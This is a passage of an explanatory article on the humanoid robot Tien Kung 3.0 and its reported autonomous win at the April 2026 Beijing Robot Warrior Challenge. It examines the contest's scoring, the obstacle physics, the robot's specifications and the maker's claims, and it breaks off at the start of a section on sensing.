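# Tien Kung 3.0's autonomous win at the 2026 Beijing Robot Warrior Challenge

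## What happened at the Robot Warrior Challenge in April 2026?

The Beijing Yizhuang Robot Warrior Challenge is an obstacle contest for legged robots, with tasks that imitate disaster sites and other dangerous workplaces. It was first held on 18 April 2026 in Beijing E-Town, an economic and technological development area in the south-east of the city. Two days later, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid, 2026) announced that Tien Kung 3.0, a two-legged robot it had built that is about as tall as an adult, had won with the highest overall score and received the "Warrior Intelligent Mobility Award". It also said that nobody had steered the robot on the course.

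Tien Kung, spelled Tiangong in some English-language reports, is a family of robots. X-Humanoid launched version 3.0 on 10 February, less than ten weeks before the contest, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026). The contest was also new, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026), a notice of 12 March, presented it as an addition to that year's humanoid half-marathon under the name Robot "Baturu" Challenge. *Baturu* is a Manchu word for a brave warrior.

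Preparation had begun in January, with registration and online training. A training camp for both events opened on 8 March with nearly 40 participants, a figure that does not show how many entered the Warrior Challenge. The plan was to train them for 45 days and then recommend at least ten of the best teams for the April competitions. A local support programme, the E-Bot Hub, offered the selected teams free laboratories, practice robots, technical mentors and money for materials, so a team could prepare without owning a robot.

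### Body types and control modes

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and a roughly human shape. Makers call a humanoid "full-size" when it is about as tall as an adult, but many competition robots are much smaller. A quadruped is a four-legged robot. Some quadrupeds have wheels at the ends of their legs, so they can roll over flat ground and step over obstacles.

Balancing on an obstacle course is harder with two legs than with four. A quadruped walking slowly can keep three feet on the ground while it moves the fourth, with its weight over the triangle formed by those three. A humanoid has only one foot on the ground when it lifts the other. If it steps on a loose block or the edge of a gap, it has very little time to correct its balance before it falls.

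Robots in such contests also differ in who directs them. In remote operation, a person sends the robot movement commands during the run, such as walk forward, turn left or stop. The robot's own software still drives the joints and keeps the body upright, because no human could control two dozen motors by hand fast enough. The operator watches the course and decides where the robot should go. Operators need practice, and a team of secondary-school pupils who entered a humanoid in the October 2026 contest practised using the remote control beforehand, according to the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *助推机器人从“跑跳展示”转向“实战作业” 2026机器人勇士挑战赛秋季赛18日开赛* (2026).

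In an autonomous run, the robot's own sensors and software control its movements after the start. The software has to detect each obstacle, work out a way across it and correct the robot's posture when a step goes wrong.

A team can help its robot without remote control by storing a route for it to follow, or by stepping onto the course to set it right when it gets stuck. X-Humanoid wrote that most of the other robots in April still needed remote assistance, preset routes or on-the-spot intervention, and that Tien Kung 3.0 needed no human intervention, remote control or preset scripts.

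For the October edition, the organisers used these distinctions to divide entrants into six categories: remote operation and autonomous navigation, each for humanoids, quadrupeds and wheeled quadrupeds (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Beijing to host robotics competition in October*). X-Humanoid did not name a category for its win in April.

### The maker's account of the day

X-Humanoid entered four teams of its own and worked with joint laboratory teams from several universities, naming only Hunan University and Renmin University of China. The university teams did their own development on Tien Kung 3.0 through an interface that the company opens to outside developers. X-Humanoid was therefore both a competitor and a supplier to other competitors. It had a similar dual role in the half-marathon the next day. Beihang University's *Beihang robot successfully completes 2026 Humanoid Robot Half Marathon*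 (2026) reports that a student team finished the course with a robot from a joint project of the university and X-Humanoid. The company did not give results for the university teams in the Warrior Challenge or say which of its own four teams ran the winning robot.

X-Humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 the only full-size robot in the competition and wrote that it had beaten smaller and more agile humanoids. But the university teams had also worked on Tien Kung 3.0, and if they ran it on the course, more than one full-size robot was present. X-Humanoid most likely meant that Tien Kung 3.0 was the only full-size *model*, possibly with several copies competing. The comparison with small humanoids also leaves it unclear whether the "highest overall score" covers the quadrupeds, which balance more easily.

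X-Humanoid did not publish Tien Kung 3.0's score, the maximum score, the runner-up or the number of entrants. *Humanoid robots take on 17 'warrior challenges' ahead of half-marathon* (Zhao, 2026) reported that teams could choose from 17 obstacles and cross them either autonomously or by remote control. A team's total would therefore depend on how many obstacles it attempted as well as how well its robot crossed them. X-Humanoid wrote that Tien Kung 3.0 "completed the course" and got through "multiple competition tasks", including a pendulum crossing and clearing barriers, but these phrases do not establish that the robot attempted all 17 obstacles.

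The contest as a whole was not fully autonomous, as a photograph Zhao published shows a team steering a humanoid by remote control. X-Humanoid claimed in the release that Tien Kung 3.0 became the first winner of "a fully autonomous Robot Warrior Challenge". That phrase must refer either to Tien Kung's own run or to an autonomous class within the contest, but X-Humanoid did not specify which.

### The half-marathon the next day

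On the morning of 19 April, more than 100 teams with humanoid robots and about 12,000 human runners started a half-marathon (21.0975 kilometres) in the same district, on separate tracks. The Warrior Challenge belonged to this main event, which drew most of the international attention. *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that a robot from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The men's world record, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in March, was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) described the winning robot, Shandian ("Lightning"), as autonomously navigated.

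The half-marathon mainly tested speed and endurance on city roads, although the organisers included slopes, curves and narrow sections. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* counts more than ten types of terrain on the route. The Warrior Challenge tested robots on single obstacles that can stop a walking robot altogether. Unlike the half-marathon, which was for humanoids, it also admitted quadrupeds.

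Tiangong Ultra, an earlier X-Humanoid robot in the Tien Kung family, won the first humanoid half-marathon in April 2025 in about two hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). X-Humanoid calls itself a "dual-title winner" on the basis of that race and the Warrior Challenge. Different robots won the two titles, a year apart and in different kinds of contest, and Honor had taken over the half-marathon title by the time X-Humanoid published its release.

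The Chinese-language Global Times reported that the race organisers multiplied each team's net time by 1.0 if its robot navigated autonomously and by 1.2 if a person steered it (李, 陶 and 陈, 2026). A remote-controlled robot would therefore have had to finish in about 42 minutes to match Shandian's 50:26. X-Humanoid did not state whether the Warrior Challenge gave autonomous robots a similar advantage. If it did, a remotely operated rival could have crossed the obstacles equally well and still have come second.

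Of the 102 teams in that weekend's race, 47 finished, 18 by autonomous navigation and 29 by remote control, according to organisers' figures that 季 (2026) reported in *一年时间，谁给机器人喂了“科技猛药”*, an article for a Chinese popular-science newspaper. A year earlier, only six of 20 teams had finished, and 李 and colleagues put the share of autonomous entrants at close to zero. By April 2026, then, humanoids that travelled without a driver were no longer rare, at least on a road. Obstacles are harder because the robot has to place each foot carefully, which is mostly unnecessary on a road.

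### Who reported what

Reporting on the Warrior Challenge itself was thin. CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, published a short photo report by Zhao at 14:20 on the day of the contest. It covers the obstacles, the two control modes and the mix of humanoids and quadrupeds, but does not name a winner. Zhao wrote in the present tense, as though the runs were still going on.

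The account of the winning run comes from X-Humanoid alone. The company distributed its press release through PR Newswire, a service that passes companies' announcements to news outlets, and some outlets printed it unchanged. Van der Hoeven's *Tien Kung 3.0 Wins Robot Warrior Challenge with Fully Autonomous Run*, written for a robotics trade site, retells the release without independent reporting and slightly overstates its claims. X-Humanoid wrote that *most* of the other robots needed help, but the article says this of the other entrants in general. The article also changes the release's "multiple" tasks to "all tasks".

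Chinese-language searches for both names of the contest, 巴图鲁 (Baturu) and 机器人勇士挑战赛 (Robot Warrior Challenge), turn up no April results list from the organisers and no independent Chinese report of Tien Kung's win. For the half-marathon, by contrast, Associated Press could take the winning time from a WeChat post by Beijing E-Town, and the organising committee released counts of entrants and finishers.

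Later coverage confirms that the spring contest took place. Ma and Zhang illustrated their September article with a photograph from Beijing E-Town of a humanoid on the April course. In October, Lu Yu, an official of the district's robotics bureau, told the Beijing Youth Daily that the autumn edition had a more complex environment than the spring one, with new tasks in explosives disposal and rubble. 池 (2026) reported in *2026机器人勇士挑战赛在北京亦庄举办 全国29支赛队现场“闯关”*, for People's Daily Online, that this second edition took place on 18 October with 29 teams. The Beijing Youth Daily article does not mention who won in April.

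Press reports or city statements support the date, the district and the rule that allowed both control modes. Only the company has reported the top score and the award, but these claims are probably true because rival teams and district officials were there, and inventing a victory in front of them would have been a large risk for a small gain. The claim that nobody helped the robot is harder for spectators to check, since they cannot easily tell an autonomous robot from one whose operator is standing some way off with a controller.

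## What did the obstacle course ask of the robots?

The April course had 17 obstacles in an outdoor arena in Nanhaizi Park. The main arena covered about 2,200 square metres, according to *2026机器人勇士挑战赛场地落成 4月18日开启正赛* (思瀚, 2026), a news item based on a post by the district authority. That area included the seating, the judges' area and the prize-giving area, so each obstacle had less than 130 square metres on average. The robots therefore faced a series of short tests rather than one long route.

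The organisers sorted the obstacles into four groups: those for every type of robot, those for humanoids only, those for quadrupeds only, and a bonus group. The Beijing government (2026) described the course as combining disaster simulation with "functional task modules". That presumably means the robots had to handle objects as well as cross difficult ground.

### Rules and scoring

According to 思瀚, robots earned points for the obstacles they passed within a time limit, and the highest total won. Speed helped only by leaving time for more attempts, so if all obstacles carried equal points, a robot that crossed eight slowly would beat one that crossed seven quickly.

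The notices and press reports on the April contest do not give the time limit, the points for each obstacle or any obstacle's dimensions. They also do not specify whether robots lost points for falling, whether a robot could try again after a failure, or how much a team could help a robot in the autonomous class.

Other organisers did announce such rules that month. At a robot-dog contest in Hangzhou, a robot that failed a stage had to restart it while the clock kept running, according to eHangzhou's *Can robot dogs handle real disasters?* (2026). Judges there scored the quality of each crossing as well as its speed, and gave autonomous robots an advantage. For the Beijing half-marathon, 李 (2026) reported in *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* that teams in the autonomous class could intervene by hand in only four types of situation.

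A top score is hard to interpret without knowing how many points each obstacle was worth. Suppose every obstacle was worth one point, and a robot needed 40 seconds for an easy obstacle and passed it 95% of the time, but needed 90 seconds for a hard one and passed it half the time. The easy obstacle would earn about 1.4 points a minute and the hard one about 0.3, so a sensible team would do the easy obstacles first and might never reach the hard ones. If the hard obstacle were worth five points, it would earn about 1.7 points a minute, and the team would do better to start there. Tien Kung 3.0's score could reflect reliable walking over easy obstacles, success on hard ones, or some of both.

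The organisers also divided the robots by control mode and by body type, and ranked each group separately. If they ranked each combination of control mode and body type, as they did in October, there were six rankings and six winners. That does not fit well with X-Humanoid's claim to the "highest overall score". Tien Kung 3.0 most likely won the ranking for autonomous humanoids. The company may also have compared the robot's total with those of the other groups, but that comparison would mean little because quadrupeds had partly different obstacles.

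Ma and Zhang report that 36 teams from 19 organisations competed. If there were six rankings, each would have had six teams on average, and X-Humanoid entered four teams, so Tien Kung 3.0 may have had only a few direct rivals. Separate rankings would also have removed the need for a time penalty on remote control like the one in the half-marathon.

### Obstacles underfoot

Zhao reported narrow bridges, slopes, gaps, low barriers and doors, and published a photograph of a quadruped on stairs. 思瀚 listed several more tasks, including a row of posts and the building of a flood dam. The organisers explained the purpose of very few obstacles, so most of the links to disaster conditions below are inferred from the type of obstacle. The dimensions are illustrative and assume a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground and feet 25 centimetres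 long and 10 centimetres wide.

A robot can stand still as long as its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. Once the centre of mass passes the edge, the robot tips faster and faster. A centre of mass that starts at rest 1 centimetre past the edge will be about 4 centimetres past it after 0.6 seconds and 10 centimetres after 0.9 seconds if the robot does nothing. A robot normally catches itself by quickly putting a foot down on the side it is falling towards, but on many obstacles there is no ground there.

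X-Humanoid described the smaller humanoids in the contest as more agile, but a small robot also tips faster. If a robot's centre of mass were only 0.6 metres up, the same 1-centimetre offset would grow to about 19 centimetres in 0.9 seconds. Tien Kung's height therefore helped it balance, although it was a drawback elsewhere on the course.

**Narrow bridges** resemble a plank across a hole or the remains of a walkway. On a bridge 30 centimetres wide, the robot's two feet side by side take up 20 centimetres, so it cannot step out to the side to stop a sideways fall. It has to turn its ankles, which can move the point of support by at most 5 centimetres either way under one foot, or swing its arms and upper body.

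**Plum-blossom posts** (梅花桩) are upright posts on which Chinese martial artists practise footwork. Crossing them is similar to crossing separate blocks of debris. According to 北京青年报, the posts in the October contest tested a humanoid's balance in motion. A robot on flat ground can correct its balance by taking a longer or shorter step, but on the posts each step must land on the next post, so the robot has to correct its balance before or after the step.

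**Gaps** imitate broken floors and bridges. 北京青年报 said that one October obstacle, a broken bridge modelled on a raised deck after an earthquake, tested whether robots could judge footholds and stay upright where the support was interrupted. A robot can step over a gap shorter than its stride, but Zhao wrote about robots jumping. A robot moving forward at 1.5 metres per second takes 0.4 seconds to travel 60 centimetres through the air. To stay airborne that long, it must take off at about 2 metres per second upwards, which lifts it 20 centimetres, and then absorb a landing at the same downward speed without tipping over.

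**Slopes** represent embankments, ramps and tilted floor slabs. On a 20-degree slope, the foot slides unless the coefficient of friction between sole and surface is at least 0.36, the tangent of the angle. Wet or dusty boards may not provide that much grip. The ankle also has to bend by 20 degrees to keep the sole flat on the slope, and the robot has to brake at every step on the way down.

**Stairs** are in almost any building that rescuers have to search. To climb them, a robot has to lift its whole weight with one leg at each step. Going down is often more awkward, because the robot's legs can block its cameras' view of the next step, and a foot that lands half over the edge tips the body forwards. Zhao's photograph does not show whether humanoids had to use the stairs as well.

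### Low barriers, doors and objects to move

A **low barrier** resembles a fallen beam or a pipe hanging across a corridor, and it puts tall robots at a disadvantage. A robot 1.2 metres tall can walk upright under a bar at 1.3 metres, while one of 1.7 metres has to lower its head by more than 40 centimetres and keep walking. Bending the legs puts more load on the knee motors, because the structure of the legs carries most of the weight only when they are nearly straight. When the robot stands on one leg with the knee 20 centimetres in front of the line of its weight, that knee's motor has to supply about 120 newton metres of torque.

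To get through a **door**, a robot has to find the handle, grip and turn it, and walk through the frame while the door moves. The door also pushes back, so pressing on it at a height of 1 metre with a force of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram object, shifts the robot's point of support by about 5 centimetres, a fifth of the length of its foot. To pull a door open, the robot has to step back out of its way without letting go.

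The Beijing Municipal Government listed transporting supplies among the emergencies that the course simulated, and the flood-dam task presumably also involved carrying. A five-kilogram sandbag held 40 centimetres in front of the body moves the combined centre of mass forwards by about 3 centimetres, so the robot has to lean back to keep its balance, then straighten up when it puts the bag down.

X-Humanoid listed barrier breaching and obstacle clearance among the tasks that Tien Kung 3.0 completed. It did not describe the barriers or say whether the robot used its hands, its legs or its whole body on them. The equivalent task in a disaster would be clearing a blocked passage. A robot leans into a heavy object to push it, so it can lose its balance if the object suddenly gives way.

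Two task names are too vague to show what the robots had to do. 思瀚 listed a "rapids climb", which suggests a flood, but it is unclear whether the robots encountered any real water. X-Humanoid listed "forward progression", which could describe almost any walking task. Van der Hoeven changed this to "forward movement across unstable terrain", but X-Humanoid had not mentioned unstable terrain for that task.

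It is also unclear whether the April course included real rubble. The Beijing Municipal Government wrote in March that robots would have to cross rubble, and X-Humanoid wrote that the contest tested robots in earthquake debris, chemical hazards and collapsed structures. But the district official who introduced the October contest presented complex rubble as something new. The April robots probably crossed solid, purpose-built obstacles that stood in for rubble, and little or no loose debris, which can shift underfoot.

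Crossing any of these obstacles involves both seeing and balancing. Guo Yijie, who heads a humanoid robotics division at X-Humanoid, called perception-based whole-body control the biggest challenge in obstacle racing (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). He was speaking about a different event, in August. He added that falls are normal in competition and that his team trains its robots to get up quickly.

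### Walking past a pendulum

X-Humanoid listed "pendulum traversal" first among its completed tasks, again without describing it. The obstacle was presumably a weight that swings across the robot's path, as a loose cable or a hanging piece of damaged ceiling might. Unlike a gap or a staircase, a pendulum moves, so the robot also has to time its crossing.

The time a pendulum takes to swing across and back again is its period, *T*. For small swings it depends only on the length *L* and the acceleration of gravity *g*:

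*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

For a length of 1.5 metres and *g* = 9.81 metres per second squared, the period is about 2.5 seconds. The weight crosses the middle of the path twice in each period, or about every 1.2 seconds. A heavier weight swings at the same rate, and a wider swing takes only slightly longer.

Suppose the weight is a ball 30 centimetres across that swings 80 centimetres to either side, and the robot is 50 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres from front to back. The ball misses the robot when its centre is more than 40 centimetres from the middle of the path, which is half the robot's width plus half the ball's. The ball is that far out about two thirds of the time, so the path is alternately open for about 0.8 seconds and blocked for about 0.4 seconds.

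To get past, the robot must travel 70 centimetres, its own depth plus the width of the ball, during a single opening. If it enters the moment the path opens, it needs a speed of at least 0.85 metres per second. It then has about 0.1 seconds to spare at 1 metre per second, and about 0.3 seconds at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace for a person.

The robot must also be moving at that speed when it enters. If it starts 1 metre away and approaches at 1 metre per second, it has to set off a second before the path opens, while the ball is still on the opposite side of its swing. It therefore has to predict the swing, which is possible because the rhythm is regular. It also has to time its steps to fit that prediction, because a walking robot cannot change speed freely while one foot is in the air.

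A slow robot could instead let the ball hit it. The ball in this example moves at about 2.1 metres per second at its lowest point. If it weighs 2 kilograms and stops dead against the robot, it pushes the robot sideways at about 0.07 metres per second. The robot can stay upright by shifting its point of support about 2 centimetres, which is possible within the width of one foot. A 10-kilogram ball would require a shift of about 11 centimetres, so the robot would have to step quickly to the side. The weight, length and swing width of the April pendulum determine whether a robot had to time its crossing or could simply take the hit.

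### What "completed the course" can mean

One of the four groups of obstacles was for quadrupeds only, so Tien Kung 3.0 cannot have crossed all 17 obstacles. The number open to humanoids in April is unknown. In October, when the organisers used the same kind of division, ten of the 14 obstacles were open to humanoids.

Teams could also choose among the obstacles open to them. X-Humanoid's statement that the robot "completed the course" could mean that it passed every obstacle for humanoids or, more loosely, that it passed only those its team had selected or reached the end after failing some. The company named just three tasks. No known rule prohibited skipping a difficult obstacle, and the only certain consequence was losing the points the robot could have earned there.

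### Practice before the contest

The training camp had outdoor obstacle courses that recreated working conditions. It opened only 41 days before the challenge, so no team could complete the planned 45 days in time. According to 思瀚, the organisers had finished the arena by 2 April and were opening the real course to entrants for practice. 思瀚 named Tien Kung's team among those that had registered, but there is no record of whether it practised there.

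Practice on the real obstacles makes a course much easier, even for an autonomous robot. A team can measure the bridge, copy it in a simulator and train the robot on that exact width. It can find out which board is slippery and where sunlight interferes with the cameras, and adjust the software. It can also decide which obstacles to skip. None of this requires a stored sequence of movements, so X-Humanoid's claim that the robot used no preset scripts could still be true.

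Practice helps more when a course has more obstacles. A robot that passes each obstacle nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten in a row. If practice raises its success rate on each obstacle to 99 in 100, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Every team could benefit from practice, so it does not make the ranking unfair. But a robot entering a collapsed building would face obstacles that nobody had measured, and its success rate could be far lower there than in the arena.

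## Who built Tien Kung 3.0, and what kind of machine is it?

X-Humanoid develops its own robots and gives other developers shared technology and production facilities. It registered as a company in Beijing E-Town in November 2023 to build common hardware and software platforms for the industry, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023). Gasgoo's *Beijing Humanoid Completes First Round of Market Financing Exceeding 700 Million Yuan* names five founders: Jingcheng Machinery Electric, the electronics company Xiaomi, the robot maker UBTECH, E-Town Robotics and Shoucheng Capital. The Wire China reported that X-Humanoid's general manager, Xiong Youjun, is also a co-founder and the chief technology officer of UBTECH.

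In October 2024, China's industry ministry and the Beijing city government made the company a joint national and local innovation centre for robotics, according to the World Robot Conference's *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics Co., Ltd*. In January 2026, the company opened a pilot factory for companies, universities and research institutes, and presented its 1,000th customised prototype robot (Guo, 2026, *Beijing center opens platform for scaling up humanoid robots*). Small teams can have prototypes built and tested at the factory without owning a production line. This public role helps explain why X-Humanoid supplied robots to university teams that entered the same contest.

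### The district's stake in the company

State-owned companies from the district that hosts the Warrior Challenge have invested in X-Humanoid. In a July 2025 brochure, X-Humanoid (2025) listed E-Town Robotics, UBTECH, Jingcheng and Xiaomi's robotics company among its shareholders, but gave no percentages. E-Town Robotics (2026) describes itself as a wholly state-owned company under Yizhuang Holdings. Its business includes running industrial parks, investing in robot companies and organising events. It lists the first humanoid half-marathon among those events, but not the Warrior Challenge.

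E-Town Capital, a state-backed investment company, joined X-Humanoid's first financing round on 3 February 2026, about ten weeks before the contest. The round raised more than 700 million yuan (100 million dollars), according to Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026). The search company Baidu and Beijing's robotics industry fund also invested. The fund has a target size of 10 billion yuan and had registered in the same district two years before the round, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Accelerates Development of Its Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2024).

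These investors gain if X-Humanoid does well, and the district gains if its contest attracts attention, but there is no evidence that these overlapping interests influenced the judging. A company from elsewhere could win the weekend's main prize, as Honor did in the half-marathon the next day, although judges may have less discretion over a finishing time than over an obstacle score.

### From a walking robot to a working one

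The first Tien Kung was 1.63 metres tall, weighed 43 kilograms and had no human-like hands, according to New Atlas' *AI and Humanoids*. It could jog at 6 kilometres per hour and adjust its gait on slopes and stairs without using its 3D cameras. It was mainly a platform for work on walking and running.

In March 2025 X-Humanoid and UBTECH began taking orders for a research edition at 299,000 yuan, or about 41,000 dollars. Laboratories could develop their own software on it. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH's full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025) gives the robot's height as 170 centimetres and its speed as 10 kilometres per hour.

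Tien Kung Ultra, the family's running model, won the 2025 half-marathon at an average of 7.9 kilometres per hour. That August it ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, or 16.7 kilometres per hour. X-Humanoid also treated these races as durability tests, because running for hours subjects a robot's joints to many thousands of impacts.

Tien Kung 2.0 was meant for manual work. X-Humanoid (2026) reported that the robot sorted parts at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas, in January 2026, and used its left arm when the right one missed. The company also wrote that the robot was moving bins at a Foton Cummins engine plant.

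Version 3.0 is meant to combine strong legs with useful arms. Beijing Daily's *“天工3.0”下半年开启规模化量产* (2026) described it as better at work than the marathon-running Ultra. The planned jobs include production lines, warehouses, customer service and maintenance in difficult environments. X-Humanoid groups many such jobs under the label "3D", for dirty, dangerous or dull, according to Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026). In August 2026, the robot greeted visitors and presented a car at the World Robot Conference.

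### What the specifications mean

Humanoid.Guide's *Tien Kung 3.0*, an entry in a robot directory, has the fullest list of specifications. It gives the robot's height as 169 centimetres, its weight as 62 kilograms, and its peak joint torque as 400 newton metres, with 43 degrees of freedom. The directory marks the entry "Not verified" and classes the robot as a prototype. X-Humanoid's launch release, carried in RoboticsTomorrow's *X-Humanoid Introduces Embodied Tien Kung 3.0* (2026), contains none of these figures. They are plausible for a robot of this kind, but nobody outside the company is known to have measured them.

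A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder that can swing forwards, lift sideways and twist has three. A leg needs six to place its foot at any point within reach and at any angle, which matters on a slope or a tilted block. Humanoid.Guide assigns 12 of Tien Kung 3.0's 43 degrees of freedom to the hands. If each leg has six, 19 remain for the arms, waist and head.

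The first Tien Kung had only three joints in each arm. Three joints are enough to move the end of the arm to a chosen point, but not to control its angle as well, so the robot would have trouble turning a door handle. Extra joints in the waist help a robot bend under a bar or lean back while carrying a load. The Tien Kung 3.0 launch materials mention kneeling, bending and turning in confined spaces.

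Torque, or turning force, is a force multiplied by its distance from the joint. A torque of 400 newton metres can hold a 100-kilogram weight at the end of a horizontal lever about 40 centimetres long. Walking in a crouch under a low bar takes about 120 newton metres at the knee. Jumping from one leg would take about 220 at the same knee, if the leg pushes over 25 centimetres and leaves the ground at 2 metres per second.

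A motor can produce its peak torque only briefly, because the heat in its windings rises roughly with the square of the torque. A joint working at 400 newton metres heats up about 11 times as fast as one working at 120. Humanoid.Guide does not specify which joint reaches 400, for how long or at what speed. The figure suggests the robot has reserve strength for a jump or a sudden recovery step, but it does not show how high the robot can jump.

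UBTECH sells a version of Tien Kung with the same weight and number of degrees of freedom as Tien Kung 2.0. RBTX's *UBTECH Walker Tienkung EI* lists this version at 73 kilograms, with a maximum joint torque of 300 newton metres. That is 4.1 newton metres per kilogram, compared with 6.5 for Tien Kung 3.0, a large improvement if both sellers measured torque the same way. Tien Kung 3.0's torque is not exceptional among current robots. The T800, a humanoid from the Shenzhen company EngineAI, reaches 450 newton metres, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’*.

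X-Humanoid also wrote that Tien Kung 3.0 can clear one-metre obstacles. If that means one metre high, the robot's hips are probably too low for it to step over them, so it would have to put its hands on the obstacle and climb or vault. This would fit the company's claim that the robot was the first full-size humanoid to combine fast whole-body movement with touch. The control software would also have to account for forces at the hands as well as the feet.

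Humanoid.Guide lists a walking speed of 4 kilometres per hour and a maximum of 6. At walking speed, or 1.1 metres per second, the robot would barely get past the pendulum described earlier. The listed running time of one and a half to two hours is more than enough for a short obstacle contest.

#### Cameras, computer and price

Details of Tien Kung 3.0's sensors are scarce. Tien Kung 2.0 carried three 3D cameras, which measure distance by projecting a pattern of light and comparing two views of it. Version 3.0 probably has similar cameras, but Humanoid.Guide lists neither its camera resolution nor its processor.

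X-Humanoid and the chip company D-Robotics planned to start delivering the mass-production model in the second half of 2026, with D-Robotics' S600 chip on board. To fit the robot's AI models onto the chip, they reduced the main model to less than a fifth of its original size, according to Gasgoo's *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics* (2026). One method was distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A smaller model needs less power and can respond faster, which helps when a robot is losing its balance. It is unclear whether the robot that competed in April already had this chip.

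Humanoid.Guide lists Tien Kung 3.0 at 125,000 dollars. The T800 starts at 25,000 dollars and the full-size H2 from Unitree, another Chinese maker, at 29,900, though basic versions of such robots often lack the hands and computers that come with more expensive ones. TMTPost's *北京人形全尺寸通用人形机器人天工3.0将于2026年下半年量产交付* reported that mass production should cut Tien Kung 3.0's total cost by more than half. Even if its price fell by the same proportion, it would still be about twice these rivals' starting prices.

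### Why size matters

X-Humanoid emphasised that its robot had beaten smaller ones. To see what difference size makes, compare Tien Kung 3.0 with a robot 1.2 metres tall that weighs 30 kilograms and has the same proportions. The energy of a fall is at most *mgh*, where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *h* the height of the centre of mass. If that height is 0.90 metres for the large robot and 0.64 for the small one, the energies are:

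62 × 9.81 × 0.90 ≈ 550 joules

30 × 9.81 × 0.64 ≈ 190 joules

The large robot therefore hits the ground with almost three times the energy. Some of the difference comes from its greater mass, which also provides more material to absorb the blow, but it still has to absorb about 40% more energy per kilogram. If each robot tips over like a rigid pole, the large one's head also hits the ground faster, at about 7 metres per second compared with about 6 for the small one.

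The other figures in the table use the same assumptions, with legs half the robot's height and feet of 25 and 18 centimetres.

| | Tien Kung 3.0 | Small robot |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque on one bent leg | 120 N·m | 42 N·m |
| A 17 cm stair, as a share of leg length | 20% | 28% |
| A 60 cm gap, as a share of leg length | 71% | 100% |
| Shift in the point of support when pushing a door with 30 N at a height of 1 m | 5 cm, a fifth of the foot | 10 cm, more than half the foot |

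The large robot has an advantage on stairs, at gaps and at doors. It also has an advantage in carrying, since a five-kilogram sandbag adds 8% to its weight and 17% to the small robot's. It also benefits from its size because it tips more slowly.

Low bars are easier for the small robot. Its narrower feet leave about 16 centimetres of free width on a 30-centimetre bridge, compared with 10 for the large robot, so it has more room for a corrective step. Its whole foot also fits on a post 20 centimetres across, while the large robot's foot would stick out. However, widely spaced posts would be harder for the small robot to reach. A small robot can also tolerate more falls, both in training and in the contest.

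The course therefore did not simply favour small robots, and Tien Kung 3.0's size would have been an advantage on several obstacles.

X-Humanoid has since built a small robot, Tien Kung Omni, which it presented in August 2026. It is 1.35 metres tall and weighs 39 kilograms, so a fall would release about half as much energy as a fall by Tien Kung 3.0. It can crawl on its elbows and legs, and Beijing News' *天工机器人家族添丁，身高1.35米的天工Omni干活能力满分* (2026) described it as better suited to narrow spaces and emergency rescue.

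### Wise KaiWu and the open platform

Wise KaiWu, also spelled Huisi Kaiwu, is the software platform that X-Humanoid uses on its robots. The company divides it into a "brain", which plans tasks, and a "cerebellum", which carries them out.

The planning part includes a vision-language model, which interprets images and written or spoken instructions, and a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. Told to clear a passage, the planning part might identify a box as the obstruction and divide the job into walking to the box, gripping it and putting it aside. The part that controls movement includes navigation, whole-body control and a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. X-Humanoid wrote that its model for sorting parts runs at more than 60 hertz, so it can issue a new command at least every 17 milliseconds. Another component coordinates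 several robots.

An obstacle course mostly tests navigation and whole-body control. Crossing a narrow bridge takes little language or long-term planning, so success on the course is little evidence of how well the planning part works. The company published figures for that part, such as 95% accuracy in calling commands, without describing the test.

X-Humanoid has released much of its technology to outside developers. Its February 2026 list includes the robot body, a motion control framework, several AI models, training tools and two datasets. RoboMIND contains 107,000 recordings of robots performing 479 tasks, and ArtVIP contains more than 200 simulated objects with moving parts. Both cover object handling, so they would help a team much more with a door than with a row of posts. The list does not include a trained policy for crossing obstacles, so an outside team might still have to produce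 its own.

Tien Kung 3.0 also supports ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs, and has connectors for extra tools. For Tien Kung 2.0, X-Humanoid listed open interfaces at several levels, from single joints to whole movements. A team that controls the joints directly has to write its own balancing software, while a team that only sends commands such as "walk forward" relies on X-Humanoid's. If the university teams in April only sent such commands, their robots' balance on the obstacles was also largely X-Humanoid's achievement.

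## How does a walking robot see the ground and choose its steps?

On an obstacle course, a walking robot's own software has to work out where each foot should land, even when a person is steering, because a command such as "walk forward" does not specify it. Usually, sensors first measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, and software estimates the robot's position and tilt. The software then combines the measurements into a map of ground heights. Finally, a planner or a neural network picks a route and, for each step, a foothold where the robot can keep its balance.

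X-Humanoid did not name Tien Kung 3.0's sensors in its release on the April win, but its researchers described the perception systems of earlier Tien Kung robots in three papers in 2025. Guo Yijie, who heads one of the company's robotics divisions, co-wrote all three.

### Measuring distances

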